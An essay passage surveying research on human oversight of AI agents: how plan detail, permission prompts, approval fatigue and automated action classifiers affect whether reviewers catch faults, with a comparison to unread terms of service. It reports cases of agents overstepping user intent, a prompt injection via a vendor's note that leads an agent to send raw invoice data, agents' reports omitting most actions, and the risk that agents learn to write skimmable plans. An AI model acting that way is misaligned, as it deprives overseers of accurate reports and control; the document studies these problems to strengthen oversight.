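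### What a shorter plan would fix

A more abstract plan mainly saves reviewers time. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need an hour and a half to read the database plan's 600 commands, but less than five minutes to read the 30 steps. Reading commands may be faster or slower than reading code, but the commands would still take about twenty times as long as the steps. A reviewer who is only going to spend ten minutes has time to read the steps properly, but not the commands.

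It is harder to tell whether reviewers miss more in a longer text even when they spend as much time on each line, because neither the Cisco data nor the pull request data kept reading time per line constant while the length changed. The working memory experiment by Baum and colleagues suggests that a longer plan could have this effect by putting related steps further apart.

Order needs a different remedy, because Fregnan and colleagues found their effect in five files totaling about 250 lines, which is within the limit that Smart Bear recommends. Presumably nobody tires before the end of a five-line summary, but they might with a plan of 30 steps with notes. Moving the important part forward helps. The steps of a plan have to stay in the order they will happen, so the agent could leave step 22 where it is and also mention it at the top.

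Showing a plan in less detail makes faulty lines less rare. One faulty step in 30 is 3% of the lines, while one faulty command in 600 is 0.2%. But if one plan in a hundred is faulty, showing less detail doesn't change that. A reviewer who has stopped expecting faults will pass a short plan as readily as a long one, and repeated approval prompts could make this worse. Airports occasionally insert images of fake weapons to keep screeners alert, and a company could similarly plant faulty plans among the real ones.

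These gains apply only to faults that the shortened plan still shows. The chance of catching a fault is the chance that the plan shows it, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices it there. Abstraction lowers the first chance and raises the second. Suppose reviewers notice 61% of the faults visible in a short plan and 36% of those in a long one, borrowing the best and worst results for the discount bug. Reviewers then catch more faults with the short plan only if it shows at least 59% of them, because 0.36 ÷ 0.61 is about 0.59. The 30 steps of the database plan show one fault out of two, so on these figures reviewers would catch slightly fewer faults with them than with the 600 commands. The 30 steps would be better if a reviewer facing 600 commands noticed fewer than about 30% of the faults, which seems quite possible for someone with only ten minutes. The five phases show neither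 fault, so reviewers could not catch either by reading them.

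## What happens when people check AI agents at different levels of detail?

Since 2025, several research groups have watched people check the work of AI agents. Most tested people on a trace, the record of what an agent did, rather than on a plan of what it would do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

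### An agent at the aquarium

The agent in these studies works in a web browser. Its interface, Magentic-UI, first shows a plan that the user can edit, then a trace with a line of text for every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the opening study, people gave the agent three jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six people, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The price also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and only two people noticed that the agent had assumed it didn't.

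The other jobs went better. One of nine pizza orders failed, as did five of ten recipe searches. The failed pizza order shows that a trace can be wrong. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart held only two.

The figure of 10 in 12 measures how often the person and the agent both failed, so a better agent would lower it even if people checked no more carefully. The errors themselves are more informative. An estimated price takes up one line of a long trace, and the plan could not have shown the estimate because the agent learned only partway through that the price was missing. A plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would have looked fine to anyone.

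### Three summaries of finished work

People complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written explanation of the answer, with links to supporting screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used all three to judge whether finished answers were correct. They could open the full trace at any time.

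| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

This ranking is weak evidence. The percentages in the second column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each summary also came with its own questions, only two of which had wrong answers. If the flowchart's two happened to be hard ones, it would have come last however good it was. People also spent the most time on the requirements and opened the full trace most often when using them, so the extra effort may explain some of the advantage.

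The participants' explanations are better evidence about why people miss errors. Those who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the process. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a reasonable-looking process persuades people that the agent carried it out properly. We make the same inference when a competent coworker describes a sensible method, and we are usually right. But an agent can find the right table on the right website and copy the wrong number, and a flowchart of its steps will look the same as if it had copied the right one.

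An overview of the process does help people notice some missing steps, though it may not show that a step was done badly. One participant caught a mistake because the agent had no step for checking whether the writer of a review had a child, as the question required. Likewise, the database plan's 30 steps reveal the late check but not the open folder.

The three summaries differed in what they described as well as in how much they showed. The flowchart listed what the agent did, and the checklist listed what had to be true of the answer. So the comparison suggests that people find more errors when they have something to check the work against, not that more detail helps. However, some participants found the checklist disorienting without the process around it.

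### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For their final study, the researchers combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions. The interface linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met or not met. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace, and two answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the questions across the two designs. They asked participants to spend about five minutes on each question.

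When people spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. Overall, they judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the plain trace, a difference of only two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgments were on right answers they had rejected when using the plain trace. The researchers had designed the new overview to help people find errors, but people found the same number without it.

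Their confidence changed more. On a seven-point scale, people who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 on average with the new interface and 3.64 with the plain trace. Each average is based on 11 misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large. Still, the pattern matches that of the racing handicappers, who became more confident with more facts but picked no more winners.

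The marks may partly explain this. The researchers placed them by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the trace showed it as met, even if the trace was wrong. So a green tick could repeat the agent's mistake in a more reassuring form. In a real product, software would have to place the marks, and it might make more mistakes than the researchers did or catch some of the agent's.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to so much trouble in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake.

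A graph of the process did better in a later experiment, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained an error. They understood the run better and detected more errors when they had the graph as well as the chat window. This conflicts less with the flowchart result than it seems to, because the chat window showed only a progress checklist and the run's final result. The graph added information, and clicking on any box in it opened that step's inputs and outputs. Even then, people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. A graph that leads people to the evidence may well help, but the flowchart users who judged the process by its shape stopped before reaching the evidence.

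### Plans that people could change

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the main experiment on plans that people see before execution. Its results come from 248 people, recruited online, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan with up to three levels of steps. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, so its error rates are out of date, but people's responses to its plans are still of interest.

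Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans. That plan put the two currency exchanges the user wanted in one step, but the executor could take only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out. When people could edit the plan, some split the step, and the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. The step was clearly worded and covered the whole request, so to find the fault, a reviewer had to know how the executor would interpret it, which the researchers had explained in a tutorial.

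On average, editing worsened all three plans that were already sound. For a task about setting alarms, perfect plans lost up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale after editing, and the agent's success rate fell from about 92% to just under 80%. Across all six tasks, editing had no reliable effect on whether the agent got the right result.

Participants deleted steps 394 times, more than twice as often as they added them. He et al. don't say whether the deletions caused the damage, but they could have. A plan got full marks only if it included every detail the executor needed, and a person may mistake such a detail for clutter. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". If the reviewer and the executor share one plan, a reviewer who wants it shorter may remove something the executor needs. An agent could avoid this by showing the reviewer a shorter version and keeping the full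 one for itself, but then the reviewer has to trust that the two match.

The results on trust are more troubling. When asked whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, about 87% of people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the sound ones, and about 87% trusted the flawed ones (averaging the published figures). Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate. He et al. think this is because the flawed plans were as clear and well organised as the sound ones, which is much the same explanation as Grunde-McLaughlin et al. give for traces.

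The two figures somewhat understate how good people's judgment was, because trust in a flawed plan was sometimes justified. The plan for paying the credit card was flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trust in a good plan could also lead people to expect the wrong outcome. The researchers rated the plan for a trip to Japan as perfect, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time without help. Giving people a chance to correct the agent during execution raised its success rate to more than 20%.

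### Asking a question about the plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in plans. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, each next to the draft the AI had produced by following it. Apart from the warm-up, every plan had six steps. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step, others had to imagine that an important step had failed or changed, and some had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

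The question about assumptions was the most effective at stopping people from accepting bad work, and it didn't increase their mental load. Asking both questions was no better. Participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, which is a reason not to choose a review method by asking reviewers which they like. The result also gives some independent support to the list of assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried. Someone who has to name an assumption behind step 9 of the database plan might well say "nobody else can open the folder", and then wonder whether that is true.

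Questions from the agent can help too. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a mode in which a spreadsheet agent asks questions and shows a plan before it edits anything. People answered 88 of its 99 questions. Those answers supplied 37% of the requirements that people expressed in this mode, while only 7% came in response to the plan. So people who don't volunteer a missing requirement when they read a plan may still supply it when asked. Tasks in this mode took an average of 10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8.

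### How specific a plan should be

None of these experiments asked people to choose a level of detail. Software developers make that choice every day and find it hard. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

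One developer said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." The developer's example was a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a program that just stops at T, where a good programmer would make the length of the stop adjustable. If the plan leaves out such details, the agent decides them, sometimes differently in different parts of a project. But developers can't always tell beforehand how much detail an agent needs, and writing everything down can take so long that the agent is no longer worth using. Another participant felt obliged to write "do this in Python" even though it seemed obvious.

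These developers were choosing how much to tell the agent, not how much a reviewer needs to see. But several also used the plan to judge the finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed it and checked the plan instead of the code. "I just look at the plan," one said. This saves a lot of reading, but if the plan omits a detail, the developer can miss it both before the agent starts and after it finishes.

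In an early test of *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate ordinary software, one of the six users trusted the plan panel but found the detailed view of the agent's actions overwhelming. The test did not measure whether that user's trust was justified.

### How closely people choose to look

The same plan will also get different amounts of attention on different days. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its work without checking properly. People said they checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time, uninterested in the task, or used to seeing the AI succeed. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. Some checked less deliberately, to save effort. Others realised only later that they hadn't checked properly, for example when an article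 the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills programming tasks to complete with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in only 40 did they test something related to the task's particular requirements. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, and neither could testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect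 but didn't recognise what it meant.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Dissanayake and colleagues still give a reason to think that reviewers should find out what they missed. An organisation can arrange this by planting faults and revealing them afterwards.

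More detail would not have helped these people much, because they could already see all the code. The unsuccessful ones usually lacked a specific idea of what could be wrong. A reviewer reading the 600 commands of the database plan would be in a similar position.

### From finished work to plans

The finding that people put too much trust in a reasonable process probably applies to plans too, perhaps more strongly. Someone who doubts a trace can look at a screenshot or check the answer, but someone reading a plan has no results yet and can judge only the process. The experiment by He and colleagues also suggests this, since its participants trusted tidy plans whether or not they were sound.

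A list of requirements can also be used for plans, not just traces, because the agent can write it before it starts. For the database, the list would include "a backup or a checked copy exists at all times" and "only our two machines can read the records". A reviewer can compare each step of the plan with these requirements. The list would have no ticks yet that could falsely reassure the reviewer, unless the agent added its own predictions.

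Assumptions are harder to include in a plan. An agent can list those it knows it is making, but not those it will make later, such as when it finds that a price is missing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that many assumptions arise at points nobody can predict during planning. No level of detail in the original plan will show these, so the agent would have to stop and ask, or the reviewer would have to limit in advance what it may decide alone.

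The percentages do not apply to approving plans. The participants judged whether an answer about ticket prices was right, not whether a plan would do harm, and they knew that nothing bad would happen if they were wrong. A person who has to approve erasing a company's disks may be much more careful, at least the first few times.

Nobody seems to have planted errors in a plan and shown that same plan at several levels of detail, which is the experiment that would settle how much detail to show. The Minecraft study by Köhn and colleagues varied the level of detail but planted no errors. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors, and He and colleagues used flawed plans, but both studies kept to one level of detail. Ghosh and colleagues also showed people the finished draft.

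Researchers could use the database plan in an experiment, randomly assigning people to see the 5 phases, the 30 steps, the 600 commands or the 39-line mixture. Some people would get a sound version, because reviewers could otherwise catch every fault by rejecting everything. Participants would also have to say what was wrong, because someone might reject the plan over a harmless command and never notice the open folder. Some would have ten minutes and others unlimited time, to separate the effect of the plan's length from the effect of haste.

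Such a study would need far more than 12 people. If each person judged one faulty plan, researchers would need about 57 people for each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as 39% versus 65% at the usual level of statistical significance. For a gap of 73% versus 77%, they would need about 1,800 per version.

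## Should people approve one plan or every action?

An agent can ask people to approve its whole plan once or each action separately. For the database move, they would make one decision or as many as 600.

A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action, and it shows the exact command that is about to run. If the agent asked about every command, the reviewer would see command 162 alone on the screen, with its setting "anyone with the link", just before it took effect. Reviewers don't get that view from the five phases or the 30 steps.

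### What a single command leaves out

The reviewer would also see command 421, "delete Monday's backup", on its own, and the command is wrong only because of its place in the order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harms that depend on a command's context. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

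The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and also adding the user's instructions and a log of every earlier step lowered it to 32.5%. A fourth version had the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement of what the action would do. People who saw that version approved 24% of the harmful requests, though its advantage over the log could be due to chance.

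The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with the log, so 600 prompts would take 2.7 hours without the log and 6.4 hours with it. The log also covers only past commands. At command 421, the reviewer would have to notice that none of the 420 earlier lines checked the new copy. A plan covers what the agent has yet to do, so it can show the deletion and the late check on one page.

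Even a command can leave out detail. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Like "clean up the old system", the command is a label for steps it doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, actions ran automatically, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off rather than answer hundreds per session.

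### Rejected plans and rejected commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users to approve a whole plan or individual actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and review plans more carefully.

Users' settings support the point about prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

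The rejection rates are weaker evidence. To reject a plan in Claude Code, a user picks "No, keep planning" and explains what to change. Users do this whether they prefer a different database program or have spotted a disaster, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. A 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that people are careless either, since most commands are harmless. Software doesn't get bored, yet OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of real traffic.

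A plan also covers many commands, so it gives people more to object to. Suppose someone rejects 3% of commands, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one rejection among 16 commands is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. If a typical plan covered about 16 commands, someone who was equally strict about every part of the work could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real rejections aren't independent, but the gap between the figures could arise even if people paid equal attention to plans and commands.

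### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level.

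This is good evidence that a person answering a stream of prompts is a poor safeguard, but 13.6% may be too low for people at work. The testers were not in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a disk had been wiped. Anthropic was also using the article to argue for its automated check and to announce that the check is becoming the default. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real dangerous commands are often harder to recognise.

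The decline during a session is steep but accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept catching 17% of the commands, their early rate, they would have caught about 180 instead of 143. Even early in a session, they missed five out of six. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or expected so little danger that they never looked closely, like the volunteers who searched baggage pictures for rare tools. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who got past 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

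The check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. This suggests that asking people to approve commands the check has already passed would add very little protection.

Anthropic reports no similar test for plans, such as adding a dangerous step and counting how many users object, so its data cannot show that people catch more dangers in plans than in prompts.

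People did much better in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. It presumably helped that the prompts described each action in plain language and that unwanted actions were common enough for people to expect them. Some people may have wanted the insurance, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake.

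Yan's results also give reason to doubt that people pay closer attention just because they see fewer prompts. In one version, a model handled eight routine actions itself and left ten for the person, including all seven unwanted ones. People blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than people who answered all 18 prompts. In another version, people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved most of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action.

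### When more requests make people less safe

Approval fatigue occurs when people scrutinize approval requests less as the requests accumulate, which makes past approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that learned its user's preferences from those approvals could get them wrong.

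If attention runs out, every unnecessary prompt uses up some of what the reviewer will need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this. In the simulation, an automated guard scores each action for risk, then either allows it or passes it to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed and C is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every danger in the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward.

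A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. When the guard asks for approval more often, it allows fewer dangerous actions itself, but tired reviewers approve more of them. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions and varied how readily the guard asked for approval.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to pass to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
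|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even with a capacity of ten, the best policy passes 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, because an exhausted reviewer in the model still stops a fifth of the dangerous actions, while the guard stops none of the ones it allows. The guard was also weak on these actions, which Turan chose to be hard. Turan had labelled about two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, nearly every command is harmless, so the best share to pass to the reviewer would probably be much lower.

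Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the assumed levels are too generous. The testers caught about 17% of the dangers early on, compared with the 100% Turan assumed, and about 5% later, which is below the model's minimum. Asking reviewers like these less often would preserve little attention, so the quality of the guard matters more than how often it requests approval.

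The model also treats every request as equally tiring. It would count approval of the whole database plan as one request, whether the plan had five lines or 600. But replacing prompts with a plan saves attention only if the plan is short enough to read properly.

### People judge plans, software screens actions

Some coding agents now let a person approve the plan and have a second model check the actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes changes without making them. The first approval option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". According to Anthropic's documentation, a second model then reviews most of the agent's riskier actions before they run. By default, it blocks production migrations, mass deletion from cloud storage, and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the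 agent goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, in which a separate reviewer agent approves or rejects requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

The main argument for having people approve the plan and software check each command is that each does what it is better at. Only the user knows whether moving the database this week is a good idea, or whether the sales team can manage without it for an afternoon. These questions are about the plan, so the user only has to answer them once. Recognising a dangerous setting in the 162nd command depends more on steady attention than on knowledge of the company, and software can check every command without its attention slipping.

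Developers already seem to work this way. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they concentrate their supervision on the plan so that they can supervise less later. At this stage they bring out assumptions and missing details, for example by having the agent interview them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent's actions as it worked, so for them an automated check would replace very little human scrutiny.

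Anthropic found that, among real-use sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the case for auto mode but doesn't prove it, because users chose their own mode, people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

### What people no longer see

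The objection to this division is that it hides many harmful details from the people approving the plan. A person who approves the 30 steps of the database plan and leaves the rest to a classifier will never see the public folder, and the agent's closing report may not mention it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven across 5,851 real coding sessions. Agents also don't always follow their plans, as *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in a study of 21,120 runs.

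In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who seldom do the work or look at its details gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to judge it, which leaves them least prepared when something goes wrong. If so, they will also get worse at reviewing plans. A database administrator who hasn't handled a migration in two years may no longer notice that the check comes too late. Mitchell and colleagues expect users to go on approving plans "they have not meaningfully reviewed", much as people accept terms of service unread. They also warn that if developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

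The paper names approval fatigue as part of the problem. Rather than more prompts, it recommends automated checks, reviews of related actions in batches, and planted errors that test whether reviewers are still paying attention. It limits the automated checks to properties "that do not require judgement" and treats them as a supplement to human review. The classifier in auto mode goes further, because it must also judge whether the user has consented to an action.

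Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, and it also missed some actions.

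The wording of a plan may affect the automated classifier that checks actions as well as the reviewer. Under Anthropic's current rules, an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block, but an approval that also names the branch can. A vague plan gives the classifier little to compare an action with, and the classifier may allow too much if it interprets vague consent broadly.

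Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, such as moving a customer database. If the company used auto mode anyway, the person and the classifier could catch different faults. A person reading the 30 steps might notice that the agent deletes the backups before the check, and the classifier might well block command 162. But if the person overlooks step 22, the classifier may treat the deletion as approved because the plan lists it. If the person saw only the five phases, the backups could be lost if the classifier takes "clean up the old system" as permission to delete them.

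## What do unread terms of service show about approval?

People were clicking "I agree" to pages of terms they hadn't read long before AI agents began writing plans. Most of us do it whenever we install a program or open an online account. Researchers have measured this habit on a much larger scale than the approval of plans, and courts have spent decades deciding what such an approval covers.

### One or two shoppers in a thousand

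*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used a record of every web page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007 to study 45,091 households' visits to the websites of 66 software companies. Each company posted its licence agreement online but didn't make buyers agree to it at the checkout, so anyone who opened it did so by choice.

Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about one visit in 2,200. Of the 3,534 shoppers who started to check out at some point in the month, 6 had opened it (0.17%). An average licence takes eight to ten minutes to read, but half of the visits to a licence lasted 29 seconds or less. The researchers also checked whether shoppers had learned about the terms on 25 popular review and consumer sites, and found only three who had looked at anything there about licences.

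The version published in 2014 covers 90 companies and again finds that one or two shoppers per thousand read the licence. Opening a licence was easy, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the work of reading and understanding it puts people off. An agent that shows a plan as five phases, with a link to its 600 commands, shouldn't assume that anyone will follow the link.

### A first-born child and a kidney

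Putting the text in front of people doesn't make them read it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. The students could skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. All of them had to pass through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them.

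One clause gave the company users' first-born children, and another let it share their data with the US National Security Agency and with employers. The researchers report that 98% of the students missed these clauses. Sovern, working from an early draft of the study, writes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that nine students raised concerns about the first-born clause, and that all nine signed up anyway. The claim that all nine signed up is doubtful, since 7% of students declined the terms in the published version of the study.

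The same researchers repeated the test with 500 people aged 50 or over, this time asking for a kidney in the terms. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 417 people accepted the terms and only four mentioned the kidney when asked about their concerns. The researchers infer that the other 496 probably didn't notice it. Some may have noticed it but taken it for a joke, or known that no court would enforce it. But half the participants spent less than 32 seconds on 4,741 words, so most can't have read far.

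At most four of the 83 people who rejected the terms named the kidney as a concern, and as a group they had spent no longer reading than the people who accepted. A reviewer who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily found what is wrong with it.

People's own accounts of their reading were unreliable. Participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. A company that wants to know whether its staff read an agent's plans will learn more by timing their reading than by asking them.

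### Why not reading can be sensible

Reading every privacy policy would take more time than most people could reasonably spend, so leaving them unread isn't necessarily lazy. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), by McDonald and Cranor, estimated how long it would take an American to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. The policies of 75 popular sites had a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes' reading. From monthly audience figures, McDonald and Cranor estimated that a typical user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading the policies of all those sites would take about 244 hours a year (with a range of 181 to 304), or 40 minutes a day.

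The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody had counted visits over a full year and the researchers had to extrapolate from weeks and months. Even half as much reading would still be an absurd amount to expect of people.

They also timed 168 people as each searched one of six policies for a single fact. The median time was between four and eight minutes for every policy, although the longest had nearly seven times as many words as the shortest. People apparently cope with a long text far better when they know what to look for than when they have to read it all, which is one more reason to give reviewers a specific question to answer when they read the plan.

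The benefit of reading a contract is usually small. Most terms matter only if something goes wrong, and the customer can't change them. McDonald and Cranor value an hour of leisure at $4.48, so ten minutes of reading costs about 75 cents. If one licence in a thousand contains a term that would cost the buyer $300, reading saves an average of 30 cents, provided that buyers who find the term walk away. Shoppers' behaviour partly fits this reasoning. Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free programs, which they had more reason to distrust.

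The same arithmetic gives a different answer for the database plan. At McDonald and Cranor's rate for working time, $35.86 an hour, the hour and a half needed to read the 600 commands costs about $54. Suppose one such plan in a hundred would do $50,000 of damage, and a reader would catch the fault a third of the time. Reading then saves about $167 on average. It is worth doing, at least for the company. The employee who gives up the time may see it differently, since somebody else bears most of the loss. (A later section takes up the formal theory of choosing not to look.)

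### The few readers who were supposed to protect everyone

Economists had a reason not to worry about unread contracts. In 1979, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a seller who can't tell which buyers read the terms has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, the seller will offer good terms to everyone. This informed minority argument has persuaded American judges as well as scholars.

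How many readers is enough? Bakos and colleagues compare what a seller earns in each case. Let p be the price of a program, c the extra cost of offering good terms, and r the share of buyers who read. Assume that another copy costs nothing to make, and that readers refuse to buy on bad terms. The seller earns p − c per buyer by offering good terms and (1 − r)p by offering bad ones. Good terms therefore pay only if

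r ≥ c/p

Based on what companies charge for maintenance and support, the researchers estimated that better terms for buyers cost the seller about 20% of the price. About 20% of buyers would then have to read the terms to give the seller a reason to offer them, but only between 0.1% and 0.2% did. For a $50 program, that share of readers could protect only terms that cost the seller less than about nine cents per copy.

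The 20% figure is rough, and it describes one expensive term among many. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler found that some of the 647 licences it examined offered more than the legal minimum, perhaps because companies also care about their reputations. The calculation makes it very unlikely that other customers' reading keeps unread contracts fair, but it doesn't prove that those contracts are unfair.

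An agent's plan has no such minority of readers, because no other customer will ever see it. Careful users elsewhere may persuade the developer to build a better agent, but they can't object to step 22 of someone else's plan.

### The case against disclosure

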